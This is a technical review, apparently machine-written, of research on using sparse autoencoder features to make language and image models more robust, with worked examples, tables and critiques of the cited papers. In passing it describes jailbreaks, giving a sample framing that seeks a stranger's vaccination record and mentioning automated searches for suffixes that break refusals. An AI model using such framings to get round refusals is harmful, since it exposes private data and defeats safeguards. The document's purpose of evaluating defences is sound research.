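# Using sparse autoencoder features to improve the robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation of language models

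## Sparse autoencoders and what robustness means here

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity as a few active features from a very large dictionary, and many of the features have a meaning that a person can name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

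Researchers built SAEs to find out what goes on inside models, and later asked whether a description of a model that people can read could also make the model more reliable when its input is noisy, unfamiliar or hostile. It might, because a classifier that depends on a few nameable concepts has less room to pick up accidental patterns than one that depends on thousands of unlabelled numbers. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, expected this benefit when they began testing SAEs on practical tasks. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to them, thought the conceptual arguments for it "somewhat weak". He wrote that even an SAE that split the activations perfectly into human concepts might not give classifiers that generalise much better.

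### The residual stream and superposition

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which pass this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the earlier layers. It may be a few hundred numbers long in small models, and it is 4,096 numbers long in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that several of the SAE studies use.

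There is no reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to stand for a concept such as French or anger. If we rotated the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model would behave exactly as before, so no coordinate is more likely than any other direction to have a meaning. There is more reason to expect individual neurons inside the layers to have a meaning, but even they often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and those that respond to a single thing monosemantic.

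The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in a network small enough to inspect that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, but when each feature was rarely active, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. Overlap causes what they call interference, where one active feature makes others look slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active together, though, and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint false signals, so storing the extra features can be worth the interference.

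How far this applies to real models is less certain, as the 2022 paper acknowledges. Superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons observed in models. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also look polysemantic when features are orthogonal to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) adds that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

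### How an SAE takes an activation apart

If a model packs many rarely active features into few dimensions, a second network might unpack them. In the notation of Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, the basic SAE is three lines:

- Encoder: z = ReLU(Wx + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = Dz
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the residual-stream vector for one token. The matrix W has a row for each feature in the dictionary. Multiplying x by W and adding the bias b gives each feature a score, and the ReLU function sets negative scores to zero. The result, z, is a long list of mostly zeros, in which each nonzero entry is the strength of an active feature. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the active directions in proportion to their strengths. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second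 is a penalty on feature activity, weighted by λ. Training uses no labels; a person or another language model names each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active.

In a toy example, the activation is x = (2.5, −1.5, 0.3), and there are six features, one in each direction along each axis. The encoder uses the same directions, with a bias of −0.5 for every feature.

| Feature | Direction | Direction · x | With bias | After ReLU |
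|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | −1.5 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −1) | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |

Two features are active, so L0, the number of active features, is 2. The decoder outputs 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.0 × (0, −1, 0) = (2.0, −1.0, 0). This differs from the original by (0.5, −0.5, 0.3), a squared error of 0.59. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.1 × (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.3, so the total loss is 0.59 + 0.3 = 0.89.

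Most of that error comes from the bias, which silenced the faint feature 5 but also took 0.5 off the two features that mattered. Designers have tried several ways round this:

- An L1 SAE, the version above, charges for the sum of the activation strengths, which pulls all of them towards zero, the strong ones included.
- A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used at OpenAI, keeps the k largest features, zeroes the rest and needs no charge at all.
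- A JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each feature a threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it, leaves everything above it untouched, and charges for the number of active features instead of their strength.

If the toy case uses no bias and either TopK with k = 2 or JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5, features 1 and 4 come out at 2.5 and 1.5, and the squared error drops to 0.09 with L0 still at 2. The choice of SAE version also limits its uses. Suresh and colleagues treat a jump in the number of active features as a sign of unusual input, so they use only L1 SAEs, because a TopK SAE fixes that number by design.

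The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 are active on an average token. Its reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which, for a given training method and dictionary size, using fewer active features usually makes the reconstruction worse.

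A feature that is easy to interpret can also be less reliable than its label suggests. Templeton and colleagues showed that when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is strongly active, the text refers to the bridge. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature activates when its concept appears, which a safety filter would depend on. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts also learn different features, so the dictionary is not unique.

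### Dense and sparse probes

Much of the evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. A dense probe applies logistic regression to the full activation vector: it multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. A sparse probe does the same with only k selected SAE features.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) select the k features whose average activation differs most between training examples with label 1 and those with label 0. They mostly use k = 16, for probes that a person can read through, and k = 128, for accuracy. The SAE computes its features from the model's activations, so a sparse probe has no information that those activations lack. Any advantage must come from the right rule being easier to find among a few meaningful features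 than among thousands of raw numbers.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless prompts 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four harmful-harmless pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless", which makes comparisons fair but misses one kind of failure. On unfamiliar data, a probe can rank every pair correctly even though all its scores have shifted past the old cut-off, so that it gives every prompt the same label.

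### Kinds of robustness

"Robust" covers several different things in these studies, and a method can easily help with one and do nothing for another.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Some training labels are wrong | A hurried annotator marks one spam message in five as harmless |
| Scarce data | There are very few training examples | A team has twelve transcripts of a rare failure |
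| Covariate shift | The inputs change; the rule from input to label does not | A classifier learns to spot politicians among historical figures, then meets cartoon characters |
| Corrupted text | The wording arrives damaged | Speech-recognition software splits and misspells words in a passage that the model has to answer questions about |
| Jailbreaks | Someone writes a prompt to get round the model's refusals | A request for a stranger's vaccination record claims to come from a universe where such data is public |

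Label noise and scarce data harm the classifier during training, while the test examples stay clean. Kantamneni and colleagues flip up to half the labels in two-class tasks and shrink the training set to as few as two examples. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024), which argues that features with a single meaning resist noise better, tests image tasks with up to 90% of the labels wrong. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because flipping half the labels in a two-class task destroys all the information in them. With a hundred classes and 90% noise, the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of image, provided the errors are spread evenly over the other classes.

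The remaining kinds are out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, in which the test data differ from the training data in source or form. Such tests are easy to arrange for a probe, because whoever trained it knows what data it was trained on. But it is hard to say what counts as unfamiliar to a language model trained on a large share of the internet. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a small model from scratch on simple stories with no spelling mistakes, so that any typo was new to it. They also tested full-sized models, and found that typos in 5% of the words lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66.7% to 51.0%.

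Jailbreaks differ from typos because an attacker can study a defence and try again. Some attacks use a program to search for a string of tokens that breaks the refusal when added to the prompt. A serious test runs that search against the defended model. It also matters whether the model or a probe is meant to be robust. A probe that detects harmful requests can succeed on a prompt that gets past the model's refusal, so Smith and colleagues label such a prompt harmful whether or not the model complies.

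### Four uses, and what each has to beat

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against one. Interpretable features are weak evidence on their own that the dictionary is correct. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights often get interpretability scores similar to those from trained transformers. Better reconstruction does not reliably indicate a more useful SAE either. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that the gains from newer SAE designs do not seem to have carried over to sparse probing in difficult conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that SAEs should be tested on real tasks against strong methods that do not use them. The right baseline depends on how a study uses the features.

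The most direct use of SAE features is as input to a classifier, called a sparse probe. The natural baseline is a dense probe trained on the same activations and tuned with the same care. Without this baseline, an AUROC of 0.95 might seem to show that the SAE helps, even when logistic regression on the raw activation vector would have reached 0.97.

Because the features have descriptions, a person can also read through the ones a classifier depends on and remove those unrelated to the task. This is meant to stop the classifier from relying on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Kantamneni and colleagues inspected a sparse probe meant to detect the phrase "living room" and found that one feature responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. Marks and his co-authors used this method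 to remove the effect of gender on a classifier trained on biographies, but he has since acknowledged that simply deleting the gendered words from the text also works well there.

SAE features can guide fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Suresh and colleagues do this in two ways. The first is to choose training examples that activate unusual features or that the SAE reconstructs poorly. The second is to train the model until a garbled passage activates the features much as its clean version does, using LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Extra training on garbled text could help even without an SAE, so each method needs a fair baseline. For the first, the baseline should train on the same number of examples, picked at random or by an older measure of unusualness. For the second, it should train on the same pairs of passages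 with an ordinary objective.

Finally, the SAE can stay in place while the model runs. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replace the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, which all later layers then use. Steering, by contrast, raises or lowers only chosen features. Replacing the whole activation can make the model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. Saiyed and colleagues' main result is that fewer jailbreaks succeed than against the undefended model. That comparison doesn't show whether the features are responsible, because a finely tuned attack string might fail under any disturbance of the activations. A stricter test would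 compare the SAE with an equal amount of plain noise or compression at the same layer, and measure how each affects the model's answers to ordinary questions.

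## Theory: why features with one meaning might be more robust

Researchers have offered three main reasons to expect SAE features to be robust. First, a classifier that uses only a few features is less able to fit chance patterns in its training data. Second, when a model stores concepts in overlapping directions, one small change to its input can disrupt several of them, so separating them might make the model harder to attack. Third, features with a single meaning might keep two classes further apart when the labels or inputs are noisy. Experiments on small networks support the link between overlap and vulnerability to attacks fairly well, but the theorem behind the noise argument depends on an odd choice of measure.

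### Less room to fit accidents

A linear classifier with enough weights can fit almost any set of training labels. A dense probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights, so it can nearly always fit up to about 4,000 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. A probe trained on random labels would be useless on new data.

A sparse probe with k = 16 has only 16 weights and a bias. Choosing the features is another way to fit chance patterns in the training data, since a dictionary of 16,000 features contains about 10⁵⁴ different sets of 16. But this choice adds less freedom than it seems to. A probe needs at least 2ⁿ distinct rules to fit every possible labelling of n examples, and the sparse probe has fewer than that before n reaches 300, even counting the rules across all sets of 16 (own arithmetic). Kantamneni and colleagues give their probes even less freedom, because they rank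 the features one at a time instead of searching through the sets.

Restricting a probe to a few features helps only if those features can still express a good rule. A probe on sixteen randomly chosen neurons would also have little room to fit accidental patterns, but it would classify badly. The argument therefore assumes that the SAE has gathered the relevant concept into a handful of features. A penalty on large weights is a simpler way to restrict a probe, since it leaves a dense probe with far fewer effective degrees of freedom than its 4,096 weights.

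The evidence offered for this argument is experimental. In *Beyond Interpretability*, image classifiers fine-tuned to keep each feature close to a single meaning fitted small training sets less closely than ordinary classifiers did but were more accurate on new images.

### Overlapping directions and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a change so small that a person would still give it the same label, but which makes a classifier get it wrong. Overlapping directions offer one explanation of how this can happen. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the network's reading of feature j as

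vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

Here h is the activation vector, aⱼ is the true activation of feature j, and vⱼ is its unit-length direction. The sum is the interference from all the other features, each weighted by its overlap with feature j. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change many features together in a combination that natural data would never produce.

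Suppose a hundred other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the attacker can change any feature by at most 0.05. Without overlap, the reading of feature j could shift by only 0.05. With overlap, it can shift by 0.05 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.55, eleven times as much, and most of that shift comes from features unrelated to j.

In their 2022 paper on toy models, Elhage and colleagues noted that superposition might make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Their small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, and this vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there were already good explanations that didn't involve it.

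Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a toy task. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must represent this evidence in fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the researchers can recalculate the correct answer after any change to the input, they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

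For this network they can also work out the best possible attack. To push an input from class j to class k, the attacker should change the inputs in proportion to

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. In other words, the attacker raises every input whose direction points from j towards k and lowers every input whose direction points the other way, whether or not it is evidence for either class.

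A standard attack, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, produced almost the same changes as the formula. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with ninety classes in thirty. Random directions scored about 0. The close agreement is unsurprising because the network is linear and the formula is essentially the gradient that the attack follows.

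The experiments that changed the amount of overlap are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed at every strength tested. The task partly guarantees this result, because such a network can compute the correct answer exactly, so any attack that changes its answer must also change the correct answer. But when Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, the network's accuracy under attack fell steadily. They also forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

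Overlap can also explain why an attack made for one network often works on another. In the toy task, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently when the inputs were independent, and only 5% of attacks carried over. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks then carried over.

Real image classifiers have many nonlinear layers between the pixels and the answer, so the formula no longer applies exactly. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and put a narrow layer just before the final classification. An attack that made one network mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. The correlation between predicted and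 actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

Limiting the layer to two dimensions is extreme, and it cut the classifier's ordinary accuracy from 89% to 59%. However, a similar pattern appeared without any narrow layer when weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, made the network use fewer dimensions. As the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

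The attacks behind the 0.16 figure also succeeded, so a classifier can be easy to fool even when its class directions barely overlap. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) similarly concludes, from three experiments on toy models and ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, that superposition is at least one cause. It adds that overlap would explain why adversarial changes to an image look like noise, because these changes alter many features that share directions but are otherwise unrelated.

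One rival explanation is that classifiers learn brittle patterns that predict the label in the training data but are easy for an attacker to alter. If an attack works this way, an SAE won't stop it by giving the pattern its own direction.

These results are also only weak evidence about SAEs, because the experiments change how the network itself stores its concepts, whereas an SAE leaves the network alone and tries to separate the concepts afterwards. The SAE's encoder reads each feature by projecting the activation onto a direction, so it picks up the same interference. Its bias and ReLU can remove weak interference. In the example above, a bias of −0.5 would remove a false signal of 0.05, but a signal of 0.55 would get through. When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of reading directions can remove the interference from all of them. An attacker on a language model can only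 change whole tokens, so they can't shift a hundred concepts by exactly 0.05 each. That may limit the damage, but this protection doesn't come from the SAE.

### Noise in a model with two concepts

*Beyond Interpretability* makes the argument about noise with a simulation and a theorem, both based on the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. In the simulation, an input has 40 concepts, each of which is 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The label is whichever concept is largest. An encoder with 20 dimensions either keeps 20 concepts cleanly and drops the rest, or mixes all 40 together. A linear classifier then learns to predict the label from the encoder's output. *Beyond Interpretability* reports these accuracies:

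| Features | Clean data | 90% of training labels wrong | Noisy test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept each | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Mixed concepts | 58% | 26% | 16% |

Without noise, the clean features are less accurate because half of the time the largest concept is one that the encoder dropped, which limits their accuracy to about 50%. With noise, they are slightly more accurate, by five points and three points.

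The setting also favours the clean features. With these probabilities, about 32 of the 40 concepts are active at once, so the mixed features have far more interference than they would if concepts were rarely active, which is when superposition works well.

The paper explains the reversal with a smaller model that can be solved exactly. This model has only two concepts, x₁ and x₂, with the same probabilities as before. The label is 1 if x₁ is larger than x₂ and 0 otherwise. The encoder has a single dimension, so it can store either x₁ alone, which is the feature with one meaning, or the difference x₁ − x₂, which mixes both concepts. For example, if x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, the label is 1, the feature with one meaning is 0.8 and the mixed feature is 0.3.

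The paper compares the two features by how well they separate the classes, using the criterion

J = Δμ / (σ₀σ₁)

Δμ is the distance between the feature's averages in class 0 and class 1, and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations within each class. A high J is supposed to mean that the classes are far apart and tightly grouped.

Theorem 4.1 states that, with correct labels, x₁ − x₂ has a higher J than x₁. The proof in *Beyond Interpretability* gives J = 10.16 for x₁ − x₂ and J = 6.20 for x₁. This is expected because the label depends on both concepts and x₁ carries no information about x₂.

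Theorem 4.2 covers label noise that flips each label with probability η, for any η below 0.5. It makes two claims:

- J falls for both features, but x₁ keeps a larger share of its original J than x₁ − x₂ does.
- From η = 0.25 upwards, the J of x₁ is at least as high as that of x₁ − x₂.

Wrong labels lower J in two ways. They put some members of each class into the other, which brings the two class averages closer together. The mislabelled examples also increase the spread within each class, and they increase it more when the true classes are further apart. Wrong labels therefore lower J more for a feature that separates the classes better.

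### The crossover depends on the units

However, J depends on the units in which a feature is written. If we multiply x₁ by 10, Δμ grows tenfold but σ₀σ₁ grows a hundredfold, so J falls to a tenth of its value. The classification problem is unchanged, because a classifier can divide its weight by 10 to compensate. A difference in J between two features may therefore reflect only a difference in units.

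In the space of the two concepts, x₁ − x₂ has length √2 and x₁ has length 1. If we divide x₁ − x₂ by √2 to make the lengths equal, its J rises by about 41%, and x₁ no longer has the higher J at any noise rate below 50%.

The paper says that it borrows its idea from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. The usual measure there is the Fisher ratio:

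F = Δμ² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

Here the numerator and denominator are both in squared units, so rescaling a feature doesn't change F. The next table compares the two measures. All its figures were calculated for this report and exclude ties in which both concepts are 0, so they differ slightly from the paper's.

| Wrong labels | J of x₁ | J of x₁ − x₂ | F of x₁ | F of x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.9 | 11.0 | 1.14 | 4.26 |
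| 20% | 2.58 | 2.78 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 1.59 | 1.57 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

x₁ becomes slightly better than x₁ − x₂ between 20% and 30% when measured by J, but x₁ − x₂ is still about twice as good at 40% when measured by the Fisher ratio.

More generally, when the two classes are equally common, label noise turns a Fisher ratio of F into

(1 − 2η)²F / (1 + 2η(1 − η)F)

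This expression always increases with F, so whichever feature is better with correct labels is also better with noisy ones.

The theorem's other claim does hold under the new measure. At 30% noise, x₁ keeps about 11% of its original Fisher ratio, while x₁ − x₂ keeps about 6%. But the formula shows that the share a feature keeps depends only on its starting F and the noise rate, with features that start lower keeping more. A feature with many meanings that started at 1.14, as x₁ did, would therefore keep the same share.

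The same point is simpler to see in terms of accuracy. Ties aside, x₁ − x₂ is positive exactly when the label is 1, so a classifier that checks its sign is always right. The best classifier that uses only x₁ predicts 1 whenever x₁ is above 0.375, and it is right about 76% of the time (own arithmetic). Random label noise below 50% doesn't move either cut-off, because the more likely label at each feature value stays the same. Noisy labels therefore wouldn't make either classifier less accurate, given enough training data. They do harm when data are limited, because the classifier may fit the errors. This is the argument about having less room to fit accidental patterns, which the theorem doesn't model.

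The paper's appendix makes a parallel claim about noisy inputs, adding random Gaussian noise of strength λ to both concepts. The J of x₁ overtakes that of x₁ − x₂ at λ = 0.55, but its Fisher ratio never does. At λ = 0.55, the Fisher ratio is 0.21 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₁ − x₂, and the ratio for x₁ − x₂ stays more than twice that for x₁ however much stronger the noise becomes (own arithmetic).

The peer-reviewed version, published at ICLR 2025, has the same criterion and 25% crossover as the first version from October 2024. The main change is that it limits the conclusion to "the toy model settings". In both versions, the proof mixes the two classes using weights that don't add up to 1. Correcting the weights puts the crossover in J at about 24% (own arithmetic), so the error barely affects the result.

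The 40-concept simulation is the better evidence because it measures accuracy directly. Its result might come from interference, from classifiers fitting wrong labels, or from both, and we can't determine which from the two-concept theorem.

### What the models leave out

The two-concept model doesn't describe a sparse probe very well either. It compares one clean concept with a mixture of two, but an SAE is supposed to recover both concepts. A classifier given both x₁ and x₂ could compute their difference, so it would lose nothing by having clean features. In practice, this depends on whether the SAE can recover both concepts.

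An SAE can't always recover the separate concepts. Suppose the model has stored only x₁ − x₂ = 0.3 from the example above. An SAE could learn one feature for positive values and another for negative values, giving 0.3 and 0 when the true concepts were 0.8 and 0.5. These features are exactly right if only one concept is active at a time. When both are active, the activation no longer contains their separate values, so no SAE can recover them. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions and can keep much more information, but the SAE then adds reconstruction error. Stevinson and colleagues studied the final layer of their classifiers partly to avoid this error, since they could read the class directions straight from the weights. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes SAEs as "limited by incomplete feature isolation and unreliable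 monosemanticity".

Even with a perfect SAE, a feature can have one clear meaning and still be the wrong one to use. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise positive film reviews from a website where enthusiastic reviewers nearly always give a score out of ten and the others rarely do. An SAE might well have a clean feature for numerical scores, and a method that picks the features that differ most between the two classes would rank it near the top. The classifier would then do badly on reviews from any site where nobody gives scores. None of the three arguments covers this case. The link between scores and praise would hold in a million reviews from the same site, so it isn't an accident of a small sample, and it doesn't involve overlapping directions or wrong labels. A clean feature for scores helps a person spot the mistake, but it also makes the shortcut easier for the classifier to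 learn.

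## First experiments: image classifiers and a sparse form of fine-tuning

The claim that single-meaning features bring broad gains in robustness comes from *Beyond Interpretability*, which Qi Zhang, Yifei Wang and colleagues posted in October 2024. Earlier work had mostly treated such features as easier to interpret but worse for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues argued that models with these features perform better when the labels or inputs are noisy. Almost all of their experiments use images. They tested only one language model, without using an SAE.

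### Three sets of image features

Zhang and colleagues first pretrained a ResNet-18 by contrastive learning, which needs no labels. This method trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same photograph, such as two different crops, and dissimilar features for different photographs. The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features, which is the image version of a dense probe. Their main dataset was ImageNet-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes.

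They compared these ordinary features with two alternatives. For the first, they trained a TopK SAE on the frozen network's output and gave the classifier the SAE features. For the second, they repeated the contrastive pretraining with a ReLU on the network's output, so that no feature could go below zero. Most features are then zero on most images, and the classifier uses them without an SAE.

The SAE differed from those that researchers train on language models. Its dictionary was no wider than its input, with 2,048 features for 2,048 numbers, and 256 features, or one in eight, were active on each image. Pach et al. (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that sparsity and a wide dictionary matter most for getting features with one meaning.

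Zhang and colleagues measured how specific each feature was to one class by calculating what share of the images that activate it belong to the most common class among them. The average was 1.0% for ordinary features, 7.2% for SAE features and 12.3% for non-negative ones. The 1.0% may mean very little, because ordinary features are almost never exactly zero, and a feature that is active on every image would score exactly 1.0% with 100 equally common classes. For SAE features, on average, about 93% of the images that activate a feature come from outside its most common class. Some of that spread is legitimate, since a clean feature for fur would respond to many kinds of animal, but "monosemantic" still overstates how specific these features are.

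### Wrong labels

The classifiers trained on ImageNet-100 with some of the labels wrong, and Zhang and colleagues then tested them on correctly labelled images. These are the accuracies in the October 2024 version:

| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | SAE features | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% |
| 30% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 63.9% |
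| 60% | 54.9% | 58.5% | 60.6% |
| 80% | 48.9% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The SAE's lead was large at 90% noise, at 11.5 points, but only 0.4 points at 30% noise. It also varied by dataset. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the SAE led by only 3.4 points at 90% noise. The non-negative features did better than the SAE at every noise rate on ImageNet-100, so the strongest results in the paper come from changing how the network itself learns.

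Even at 90% noise, the correct label is the most common one in each class, so a classifier with unlimited data could learn the right answer. The fall from 66.8% to 34.4% is therefore mostly overfitting. Standard remedies include a heavier penalty on large weights and stopping training early. Zhang and colleagues trained the linear classifiers for 50 passes through the data and didn't compare the SAE with an ordinary classifier that used one of these remedies. They also didn't test whether a cruder form of sparsity, keeping only the 256 largest ordinary features for each image and zeroing the rest, would work as well and make the learned dictionary unnecessary.

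They did look for a link between clean features and correct answers. In a classifier trained with 90% wrong labels, accuracy was lowest for jeans, and the feature with the largest weight for that class responded to a mixture of classes. Accuracy was highest for boathouses, and the top feature for that class responded to boathouses. On average, correctly classified images also had a more class-specific top feature than misclassified ones. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if boathouses were easier to recognise than jeans, because a visually distinctive class is both easier to classify and more likely to get its own feature.

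### Unfamiliar images and small training sets

In a second set of tests, the classifiers learned from clean, correctly labelled photographs, and only the test images changed. Some had random noise added to every pixel. Others were sketches, photographs redrawn in a different artistic style, or photographs with defects such as blur.

| Test images | Ordinary features | SAE features | Non-negative features |
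|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Gaussian noise | 28.9% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Strong uniform noise | 60.7% | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Sketches | 23.5% | 24.4% | 25.2% |
| Restyled photographs | 16.5% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Corrupted photographs | 31.7% | 32.5% | 33.6% |

The SAE features beat the ordinary ones in every row, but by less than two points. The non-negative features do best throughout. Moving from photographs to sketches lowers the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 43 points, and the SAE recovers about one of them. This table is more relevant to out-of-distribution generalisation than the headline result on wrong labels.

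Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network instead of freezing it. This experiment had no SAE either, only a ReLU on the features just before the final classification. With a tenth of the training images, the ReLU lowered accuracy on the training set from 88.5% to 83.6% but raised it on new images from 49.2% to 52.9%, as we would expect if it reduces overfitting. With all the training images, the gain on new images shrank to half a percentage point.

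The ReLU helped more when the labels were wrong, raising accuracy from 15.3% to 28.3% at 90% noise. But the plain linear classifier on frozen, ordinary features had reached 34.4% at the same noise level, so with such labels it would be better not to fine-tune the network.

### A larger test on finished image models

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used SAEs in a way closer to how researchers use them on language models. They trained an SAE on the output of each of three already trained image encoders: DINOv2, which learned from images alone; CLIP, which learned from images and captions; and a ResNet, which learned from labelled photographs. Each SAE had eight features for every number in the encoder's output. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes from either the encoder's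 ordinary output or the SAE features, and tested it on four other image sets with the same kinds of label. Each cell below gives the accuracy with the ordinary output, then with the SAE features.

| Test set | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation (familiar) | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
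| ImageNet-Sketch | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| ImageNet-A (unusually hard photographs) | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, sculptures) | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

On the four unfamiliar sets, the SAE features did better than the ordinary ones in five of the twelve comparisons and worse in seven. Olson and colleagues describe it as striking that SAE features generalise better, but their numbers don't support that. The average over those sets fell for every encoder, by 0.9 points for DINOv2, 0.4 for CLIP and 3.0 for ResNet (own arithmetic). The biggest change was a loss of almost nine points for DINOv2 on paintings and cartoons. Perhaps an SAE trained only on ImageNet photographs has too few features for art, although the small gain on sketches counts against this.

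Some of the gains aren't specific to robustness. CLIP improved by 2.4 points on the new photographs, but also by 2.2 points on the familiar ones, so the SAE seems to have made it a slightly better classifier overall.

The largest gain, 3.6 points for DINOv2 on the hard photographs, depends on a weak baseline. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the encoder, reports 75.9% on the same test with an ordinary linear classifier, 14 points above the SAE result. That score is for the largest version of the encoder, which appears to be the version used here. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 75.9% comes from the best of several classifier settings. But *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports 71.4% for a smaller DINOv2, also with an ordinary linear classifier. Olson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that more tuning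 might raise their baselines, and say they lacked the computing power to do it.

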